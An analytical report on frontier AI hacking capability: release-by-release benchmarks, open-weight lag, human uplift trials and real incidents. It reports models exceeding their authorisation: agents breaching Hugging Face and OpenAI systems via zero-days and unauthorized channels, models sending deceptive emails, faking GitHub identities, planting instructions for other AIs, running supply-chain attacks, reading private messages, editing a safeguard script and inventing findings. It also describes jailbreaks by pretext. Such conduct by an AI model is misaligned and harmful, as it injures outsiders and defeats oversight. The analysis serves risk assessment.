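Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to XBOW, which sells automated security tests of live websites. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes tests by a team of ten. The main test used open-source web applications, frozen at versions with known flaws. A model passed only if it showed that it could exploit the flaw within 80 actions.

Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when neither model could read the source code, and 55% fewer when both could. As a hypothetical example, if Opus 4.6 had missed 30 of 100 flaws without the code, Mythos Preview would have missed about 17. The flaws were already known, so memorization may have helped either model.

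Ziegler found the model better at reading code than at confirming that a flaw was exploitable. It did worse without access to the running website than without the source code, even though all the flaws in this test were visible in the code. XBOW benefits from this finding because its business is to provide that access. But many real flaws come from how a company configures or combines its software, and reading the code won't reveal them.

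The model's judgement was also uneven. It was better than many earlier models at rejecting false alarms, but it sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence did not meet the exact wording of its instructions. When XBOW asked whether commands were safe to run against a customer's website, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. In Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, another company with access found the model's output noisy and in need of heavy checking. Stenberg's team saw few false alarms among the ordinary bugs but several among the claimed vulnerabilities, so the noise probably depends a lot on the program and on how the user screens the reports.

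The other drawback of Mythos Preview was its price, which XBOW expected to be five times that of an Opus model. For the same money, a user could often get better results by letting GPT-5.5 work for longer.

### Better models, better tools or bigger budgets

When a new model finds more flaws than the last one, its developer may also have improved the tools, paid for more attempts or chosen easier programs. The number of published vulnerabilities is not enough to tell these causes apart. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just promised up to $100 million in credits for vulnerability searches, enough for about five million runs at the cost of its OpenBSD runs. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

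Comparisons that change only the model are more useful. The Firefox experiment used the same flaws for both models, XBOW ran both through its usual test, and Irregular gave Astra and Sol the same snapshot. The newer model did clearly better each time, which would be unlikely if the surrounding system mattered so much more than the model.

Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of them test exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. The ranges overlap, so the index alone does not prove that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5.

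Some of the early argument over Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Several testers had used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while members of Project Glasswing received a stronger one. The stronger version completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network, in three of ten attempts.

I think the evidence for a jump in ability is good for writing exploits and weaker for finding flaws. The number of Firefox exploits rose from two to 181 with Mythos Preview on the same target, and a difference in the number of attempts couldn't plausibly explain that. The gain in finding flaws was closer to a doubling, Opus 4.6 was already good at it, and money or better tools can make up for part of the difference. Most FrontierCyber challenges require a model to find a flaw and then use it, so Astra's results don't separate the two skills,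 but they show a large gain in the combination.

AISLE's argument that tools matter more than models is therefore stronger for defenders, who mostly need to find and repair flaws, than for attackers, who need a working exploit. Fort himself says exploit writing is where Mythos stands out. He expects small models would narrow the gap if they could run commands and test their ideas, but AISLE's experiments did not let them do either.

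## Whether every new release scores higher than the last

When testers change only the model, the newer one usually does better. But to be true, the claim that every release scores higher than the last must also hold for security variants, cheaper models and a model whose developer tried to limit its hacking skills.

### Scores by release

The table compares each release with an earlier one scored on the same test, because it is hard to follow one test from mid-2025 to November 2026. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag puzzles, and the ExploitGym scores below begin with GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The ExploitGym scores for GPT-5.5 and its security variant come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces OpenAI's own figures. The scores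 on AISI's expert tasks come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Release | Compared with | Test | Earlier score | Later score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | GPT-5 | OpenAI's capture-the-flag puzzles | 27% | 76% | Rise |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 | AISI's expert tasks | 52.4% | 71.4% | Rise |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (by June 2026) | GPT-5.5 | ExploitGym | 26.0% | 30.3% | Rise |
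| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | Rise |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | Recent browser flaws | 31.5% | 53.5% | Rise |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber (by November 2026) | GPT-5.5-Cyber | ExploitGym | 39.5% | 32.1% | Fall |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November 2026) | GPT-5.6 Cyber | ExploitGym | 32.1% | 48.5% | Rise |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 | Rise |
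| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | AISI's expert tasks | 68.6% | 48.6% | Fall |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | CyScenarioBench | 29.2% | 36.7% | Rise |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Claude Opus 5 | ExploitGym | 22.0% | 30.4% | Rise |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | CVE Rediscovery | 81.3% | 89.6% | Rise, but about level on Anthropic's other cyber tests |

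Scores rose in nine of the 12 comparisons, fell in two and were mixed in one. Each new OpenAI flagship scored higher than the last, including on other tests. On SEC-bench Pro, another security benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 63.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1% and GPT-6 Astra 85.4%. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks at the first attempt and Astra solved 88.0%.

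The table leaves out several models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and developers choose which results to publish, so nine out of 12 is not the rate at which new releases improve. Developers also drop tests that their models have mastered, on which the next model could at best tie.

The table has no row for Google because Google's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro covers only one release, so it can't show a rise or a fall. These figures aren't evidence for or against the claim that each new Gemini is better at hacking than the last.

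A model's score can also change after its release. noze reports that Astra scored 39.0% on a set of browser flaws from June to August 2026. In its November comparison, OpenAI reported 31.5% for Astra on recent browser flaws. That 7.5-percentage-point difference is larger than the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. OpenAI may have changed the flaws or the scoring, or tested a different version of Astra. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that its figures for older models may come from later versions and may differ from those published at launch. The safest comparisons are between scores that a developer published together, such as those of Sol and Astra.

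### Variants and uneven skills

OpenAI's security variants have improved less steadily than its flagships. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 13.5 points higher than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.6 Cyber scored less than two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber. The two Cyber models' scores come from announcements months apart. If OpenAI made the test stricter in between, that could explain the drop, and Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5 would be larger than the table shows. If it didn't, the newer security model that OpenAI sold to its approved testers was worse at writing exploits than the previous one.

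Which model scores higher can depend on the test. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym by 39.5% to 30.3%, but Sol was ahead on SEC-bench Pro by 79.1% to 69.8%. A customer switching between them would have gained or lost cyber capability depending on the work.

Cheaper variants usually score lower than the flagship of the same period. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini solved 32%. But a cheap model can outscore an older flagship within months, as GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on recent browser flaws. An attacker who cares about price may gain more from a release like that than from a new flagship.

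Anthropic's newest model is not necessarily its most capable. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, though that judgement concerned weapons, automated research and misalignment rather than cyber.

A new model can be much better overall but barely improve at one skill. Irregular found, for example, that Astra was hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection.

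### The attempt to hold back Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 shortly after restricting access to Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, the company said it had experimented with selectively reducing certain cyber capabilities during training. It also added safeguards, which leave the model's capabilities unchanged but detect and block high-risk requests.

Opus 4.7 improved a great deal in areas other than cyber. On a test of reasoning about documents, it scored 80.6%, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.6. But its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, Mowshowitz wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, his reading of the system card. On AISI's expert tasks, it scored 20 points below Mythos Preview and slightly below GPT-5.4. Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to have removed hacking skills that the earlier model had.

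It is unclear how much of this was due to the experiment. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a second version of Opus 4.7 in the same way but without the intervention, and compare the two. Mythos Preview isn't a suitable comparison because it was more capable in general and would probably have been ahead anyway. Opus 4.7 might also have gained little in cyber because Anthropic had concentrated on other work.

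Still, Opus 4.7 was not clearly better at hacking than Opus 4.6, so cyber ability does not rise automatically with general ability. One model is weak evidence of how easily developers could separate the two in future. The skills overlap a lot. To repair a memory error, a programmer has to find it and work out which input triggers it, which is much of the research an attacker would do. A developer that suppressed this knowledge would also make its model less useful for fixing software.

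The restraint also did not keep Anthropic's Opus line behind for long. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, released in September, was about level with the later Mythos 5.2 on most of the company's cyber tests. The restraint did not limit what other developers offered either. In the same month that Opus 4.7 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did much better on AISI's expert tasks. Holding one model back reduces what its users can do with it, but it lowers the best capability on the market only if the other leading developers do the same.

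### What ten runs can show

Some apparent rises and falls in scores are due to chance. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance.

Fisher's exact test measures how surprising such a difference would be if the two versions were equally good, so that the nine successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 attempts.

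1. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 attempts succeed.
2. In 31,060 of them, the older version gets three successes or fewer.
3. In another 31,060, the newer version gets three or fewer, which would be just as uneven in the other direction.
4. Together these make up 62,120 of the 167,960 ways, or 37%.

Two equally good versions would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they treat a difference as real. These 20 runs therefore don't show that the newer version is better, though it may well be, as other results suggest.

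If the success rates stayed the same over 40 attempts each, with 12 successes against 24, *p* would fall to about 0.01. AISI says a full-length run on its ranges costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400. That is a small sum for a government institute, though the runs also take time and need staff to supervise them.

Zero Energy gave a much clearer result from few runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if AISI had run Sol only three times, *p* would be about 0.002, and with 12 runs it would be less than one in a million. The difference between the models is therefore beyond reasonable doubt, but Astra's exact success rate is uncertain, since a model that succeeds 75% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about 3% of the time.

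Small samples can also make a better model score lower than its predecessor by chance. For example, if a new model has a true success rate of 55%, its predecessor has one of 50%, and each gets one attempt at 40 equally hard tasks, the new model will score lower about 29% of the time. So if each generation improved only slightly, we should still expect a few scores to fall. Chance can't explain the large jumps, such as the one from two Firefox exploits to 181.

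Counting only complete successes also ignores partial progress. AISI and CAISI measure the average number of steps a model completes, which can reveal a difference between two models that almost never finish.

### How far open-weight models are behind

A new release can raise the capability available to attackers even if it isn't the best model. Open-weight models matter most here because their developers can't monitor or ban users, or withdraw a model after publishing it.

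In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI measures the lag by finding an older closed model with about the same score and counting the months between the two release dates.

The size of the lag depends on the kind of task. On standalone hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five. On the network range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even at release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't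 tell whether the models stalled because they lack hacking skill or because they are bad at long tasks.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a longer lag of about eight months. Unlike AISI's figure, it covers mathematics, science, abstract reasoning and programming as well as cyber. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task:

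chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts ability into points, with each additional 200 points roughly tripling the odds of success. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek's model 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. In cyber alone, DeepSeek's model solved an estimated 32% of CAISI's puzzles, the same as GPT-5.4 mini and well below Claude Opus 4.6's 46%.

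DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI fixed its set of tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those. This makes CAISI's estimate more credible than DeepSeek's, although CAISI, as a US agency, also has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones. AISI's estimate of five months, for separate hacking tasks, falls between the two.

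Chinese developers' models do not improve in cyber with every release either. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model, but it was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was a clearer advance. AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
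|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model could run any command | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. But Mythos Preview finished more often and got further on average, and Kimi K3 never reached the last stage of exploit development, which matters most to an attacker. A model can thus be close behind the leader at moving through a weak network but far behind at breaking a modern browser. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain this difference. If so, closed developers that refuse to provide exploits may also be depriving imitators of examples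 to learn from, but this is conjecture.

Open-weight models can trail the best models by fewer months without having come closer in ability. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every eight months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means their horizon is 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as that of open-weight models. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means it is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The lag may be shorter only because both groups are improving faster. Still, the lag in months matters most to a company deciding how soon to prepare.

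### What to expect in 2027

Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027. Help Net Security quotes him as basing this on AISI's reports of a 4-to-6-month lag, which is slightly shorter than the range AISI published in July.

AISI's July range, taken literally, implies an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale about two weeks before AISI published its December results. The same range would put that model's equivalent between March and June. Haigh's forecast allows much more time. GPT-6 Astra will be almost 16 months old at the end of 2027, so the forecast could come true even if the lag doubled.

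The main reason for doubt is that the lag was measured before the largest jumps. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, let alone Astra's. Kimi K3 failed to complete a single browser exploit, which suggests that Astra's ability to exploit browsers may take longer to copy than its ability to attack networks. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. I expect that in 2027 an open-weight model will be able to take over a network like Zero Energy, but I am less confident that one will also be able to break into a current browser.

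### Rising risk without a new frontier model

Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released nothing for a year, attackers could still gain access to better models. An open-weight release that catches up with last year's frontier gives a better substitute to attackers who are shut out of frontier models. In the invented cases at the start, that is the only change from C to D, and it raises expected harm by nearly half.

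Current open-weight models already help with attacks. According to a Lawfare commentary on a warning by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, freely available models are "extremely useful" for several offensive tasks. Their safeguards do little to prevent this. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits.

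Lower prices widen access further. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its ranges costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models. For $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Claude, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's model gets less far in each attempt, so it would be a poor choice for attacking one well-protected company, but it might be the best of the three for attacking hundreds of badly protected ones.

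Pausing frontier development would therefore slow the growth of the most advanced capabilities, but would not stop older ones from spreading. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get something similar without the safeguards. The lag is 4 to 7 months, so a company that reviews its security once a year could miss it entirely.

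## Trials with people and attacks seen in the world

A cheap open-weight model adds to cyber risk only if attackers do better with it than with the tools they already have. Researchers can test this by giving people hacking tasks with and without a model, or look for signs of it in real attacks. Both kinds of evidence are much scarcer than evidence on what models can do alone.

### Trials of people with and without a model

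Few researchers have run controlled trials of how much AI helps people hack. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's staff with the company's own model. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) tested novices as stand-ins for "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on other people's code. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND.

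| Trial | People | Model | Task and comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attack | Llama 3 405B | One hour of hacking without a model, then an hour with one | Novices completed 22% more phases and experts 6% fewer; neither result was statistically significant |
| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices and 24 experts | Language models built into a code-analysis program | Working out two compiled programs, one of them with a model's help | Novices' comprehension rose by about 98%; experts' hardly changed |
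| Che and colleagues | 38 novices, 101 attempts | Mid-2025 models | Eight simple attacks, with model-written code or only the internet | 0.88 more steps with the code (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people below expert level | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three complete attack chains, with or without AI | Mostly not significant; on the easiest chain, 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants |

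The Meta trial has the weakest design. Everyone hacked without the model first, so any gain with it could have come from practice, and some people may have hurried through the second hour because they had meetings. Results varied so much between people that the trial could have detected only a very large effect, so it doesn't rule out a moderate one, even for a 2024 model.

Basque and colleagues avoided the practice problem by choosing at random which of the two programs came with a model's help. With that help, novices understood the code about as well as experts. The experts gained little, and the model's false claims sometimes misled them, especially when looking for vulnerabilities. But the researchers graded written explanations of the programs, and an attacker who understands a program still has to find a flaw in it and build an exploit.

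Che and colleagues found the clearest positive result for novices, though a second analysis of the same trial was less certain. In that analysis, a random participant with model-written code had an estimated 59% chance of doing better than a random one without it (95% interval 46% to 72%, where 50% means no difference). The weaker participants closed nearly half the gap to the best ones when they had the code. Some of that may be due to chance, since people who do unusually badly at one task tend to do better at the next with or without help.

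The RAND trial was large for the field, but still too small to detect moderate effects. If half the participants were novices, there would have been about 39 novices in each group. If 20% of those without AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 38% of those with it, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly −2 to +38 points. The 18-point gap comes from the trial, but the two completion rates are assumed. On these figures, AI might have made no difference or nearly tripled the completion rate. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI, so comparing the groups could show little.

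Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. If so, AI might increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it improves each attempt. Novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not significant either.

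The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages to get an answer. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards, whereas OpenAI bases its ratings on capability without safeguards. The same people might have gained more from equally capable models that never refused.

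### From chatbots to agents

RAND's volunteers finished in January 2026, and by the time the results came out on 28 May, the models they had used were several releases old. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The volunteers had eight hours, and almost none of them solved the harder challenges.

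However, the retest cannot show how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because they also now worked as agents, which run commands and read the results themselves. A chatbot leaves that work to its user, who may paste a command into the wrong window or give up at the first error message. In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so not every run started from the same position.

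Sperisen and colleagues ran the retest themselves, with no novices taking part. They used simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when processes got stuck. They infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. The inference is reasonable for these challenges, which had no active defenders, because the agent needed almost no help from its user.

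If agents need so little help, tests of models acting alone better indicate the uplift novices get. They are still a poor measure of the uplift for skilled attackers, who can correct an agent's mistakes and choose better targets. Evidence on skilled users is mixed. Basque and colleagues found almost no gain for experts, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams in a hacking contest and worse results for weak ones.

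The contest, run by the training platform Hack The Box, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. It was not a controlled trial. If teams chose whether to use AI, those that did may have differed in other ways, such as having members who knew how to build good tools. Another live contest suggests one plausible reason for the pattern. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes experts who gave models detailed technical instructions and novices whose vague instructions led to errors. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed only one novice, so it cannot separate the tool's effect from the person's talent.

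### Ratings that depend on help to attackers

The shortage of trials is a problem for developers whose thresholds refer to uplift. Google's cyber threshold depends on how much a model helps attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another policy, which sets its threshold at "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker looking for valuable new vulnerabilities. The policy says that trials can measure uplift but doesn't say how much uplift is material. A developer whose trial found an uplift of 18 percentage points would still have to decide whether that was material.

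Without trials, researchers have to infer uplift from other evidence. To model the harm from AI-assisted attacks, Murray and colleagues asked experts to judge how a model would change an attacker's chance of success, given its scores on two sets of hacking tasks. Nobody has compared those judgements with the results of people carrying out the modelled attacks.

None of the four trials tested professional criminals or state groups, and none used a model as capable as Mythos Preview or Astra. A trial also takes longer than a developer needs to replace the model. RAND's trial took about eight months from the first volunteer to publication, and OpenAI released five of its main models or variants in that time. Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to make developers report the uplift their models give. To do so before a release, developers would probably need smaller, faster trials that focus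 on the bottlenecks in an attack.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Professional attackers were already using agents while RAND's volunteers had chatbots. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, and it attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

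The work was divided between Claude and its operators as follows:

1. A person chose the target. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.
2. The group's software split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Several copies of Claude mapped the target's systems and searched them for flaws.
3. Claude wrote an exploit and checked that it would work. A person reviewed the findings and approved the attack.
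4. Claude collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened. A person had to approve access to the most sensitive ones.
5. Claude searched the databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. A person decided what to steal.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In an example of data theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was therefore at most about 14%. But the attack wasn't necessarily 80 to 90% autonomous, because the operator's minutes included the decisions to attack and to steal, and the figures leave out the skilled work of building the software.

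Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to spend time checking its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but did not say how often it happened, so nobody can work out how much labour the group saved.

Outsiders have good reasons to be cautious about the account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would let other security teams look for the same group in their own records. It also used the report to recommend Claude for defence. But it admitted that attackers had talked their way past its safeguards and that Claude had made things up, which a company inventing a story to sell Claude would probably have left out.

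How much Claude added is also in doubt. The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools that any professional could use, and a state-backed team could presumably have broken into some of these organisations without AI. Claude gave the group extra labour, sending thousands of requests at the peak, often several a second, and working on several targets at once. This looks more like an increase in the number of attacks a team can run than a new kind of attack.

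The campaign also shows why tests of a model alone can understate what attackers get from it. Models of the time tended to lose track of long operations, but the espionage group used its own software to keep track, which let Claude resume an attack after several days. Anthropic does not name the Claude model involved, so the case can't show what a particular generation added.

### What is known about attacks in 2026

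Anthropic published a wider report, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, attaches 37 group labels to it, compared with one for the espionage report. These counts do not measure growth, because the espionage report describes a single operation while the wider report covers many. They may also reflect better detection at Anthropic.

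The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The attackers used software that connects a model to ordinary hacking tools, plans an attack and adapts it to the results. Some of the attacks interrupted services or gave intruders a foothold.

But the weaknesses they exploited were old, and the tools gave the attackers no abilities beyond the ordinary. The NCSC said the difference lay in speed, persistence and low cost. This resembles the invented case E near the start, where cheaper attempts alone tripled the harm. The description does not include zero-days against hardened browsers, which earned Astra its Critical rating.

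Although OpenAI released Astra in September, the NCSC's description doesn't support attributing the rise to it. Astra's public version refused to write exploits at launch, and older or open-weight models could automate attacks on known weaknesses. Security teams may also have started looking harder for AI after the summer's incidents.

The attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows how little the public may learn about AI's role in an individual attack. The department, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an intrusion on 26 November 2026 and took some services offline. Two days later, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reported that the department had confirmed a deliberate attack but disclosed nothing about its source. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary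 committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack.

Burnham's statement is not a forensic finding, and the government has not said which tools the attackers used, what the tools did or how investigators recognised them. AI may have run much of the attack, or someone may only have used a chatbot to write an email. Until investigators publish more, the case is evidence of the government's concern but not of what any model can do.

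### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is much better documented, because the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI and left logs. OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards. According to *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the agents coordinated through unauthorized channels and used zero-days to get past network restrictions. They then compromised OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers in search of solutions to the test, and copied private test data into a public dataset. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

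The incident suggests that tests had understated what such agents could do. Nobody had planted a route into Hugging Face, and the agents faced a working company's defences. They found new vulnerabilities and chose their own strategy, abilities that OpenAI associates with its Critical rating, but OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, only High. Sol failed every attempt in AISI's later test on a hardened network.

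Part of the difference may come from the other model, which OpenAI had not released and which may have done the hardest work. Scale is another likely explanation. Hundreds of agents that share what they learn can try many more ideas than the single agent in an ordinary test, and one agent's success can help all the others. A test of one agent with a fixed budget could therefore be accurate for that agent but understate what a thousand of them could do together.

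Buying access to Sol would not have been enough for a criminal to repeat the attack, because the agents ran with weaker safeguards than customers get. The case is therefore stronger evidence about the model's capability than about the danger of customers misusing it. It also exposed a risk that restrictions on customers cannot reduce, since no customer was involved and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

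### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI had a smaller incident of its own in July, while comparing an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could look for tools as a real attacker would. Some models went beyond the range and targeted real people.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails, tried to manipulate the people who maintain software projects, and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. AISI traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they are not independent failures. A single bad run can include many actions, so the counts don't show that Mythos is more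 than eight times as likely as Sol to do this.

OpenAI's models also reached the public internet in a test that Irregular had meant to isolate. OpenAI stressed that these incidents happened under special conditions, with weaker safeguards than in ordinary use. That is fair, but companies also give agents internet access and broad permissions in ordinary work.

AISI then tested the behaviour in a full simulation, where the models could do no harm. The maintainers of the open-source software were simulated too, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that the target uses instead of attacking the target directly. AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did this without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched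 off, the rates were 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

Both percentages would fit 48 runs for each model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If those were the numbers, two models with the same tendency would differ this much less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Greater skill on Astra's part is more likely, since Sol may have tried as often and failed, or may not have noticed that the attack was possible.

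OpenAI's own tests led it to the opposite conclusion. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. According to Socket, this claim is based on a simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which OpenAI recorded 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one violation, Astra found a password and used it to read private messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard. Although Astra committed fewer serious violations overall, it searched for passwords more often than Sol did.

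The two results are compatible, because a model can behave better on average and still behave worse when a forbidden route leads to its goal. OpenAI's simulation covered a very large number of tasks, and Astra committed a serious violation in about one of every 1,600. AISI gave the models a hacking task in which attacking outsiders was a useful shortcut. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

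AISI's result matters most to people who run agents with few restrictions. An honest security tester might ask Astra to examine one network and find that it had attacked a software project used by thousands of others. The formula at the start, which begins with the number of attackers, would miss this harm unless it counted such agents as attackers. But the simulation was built to provoke this behavior, so nobody can use it to estimate how often the behavior happens in ordinary use.

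### Whether attacks rose with model releases

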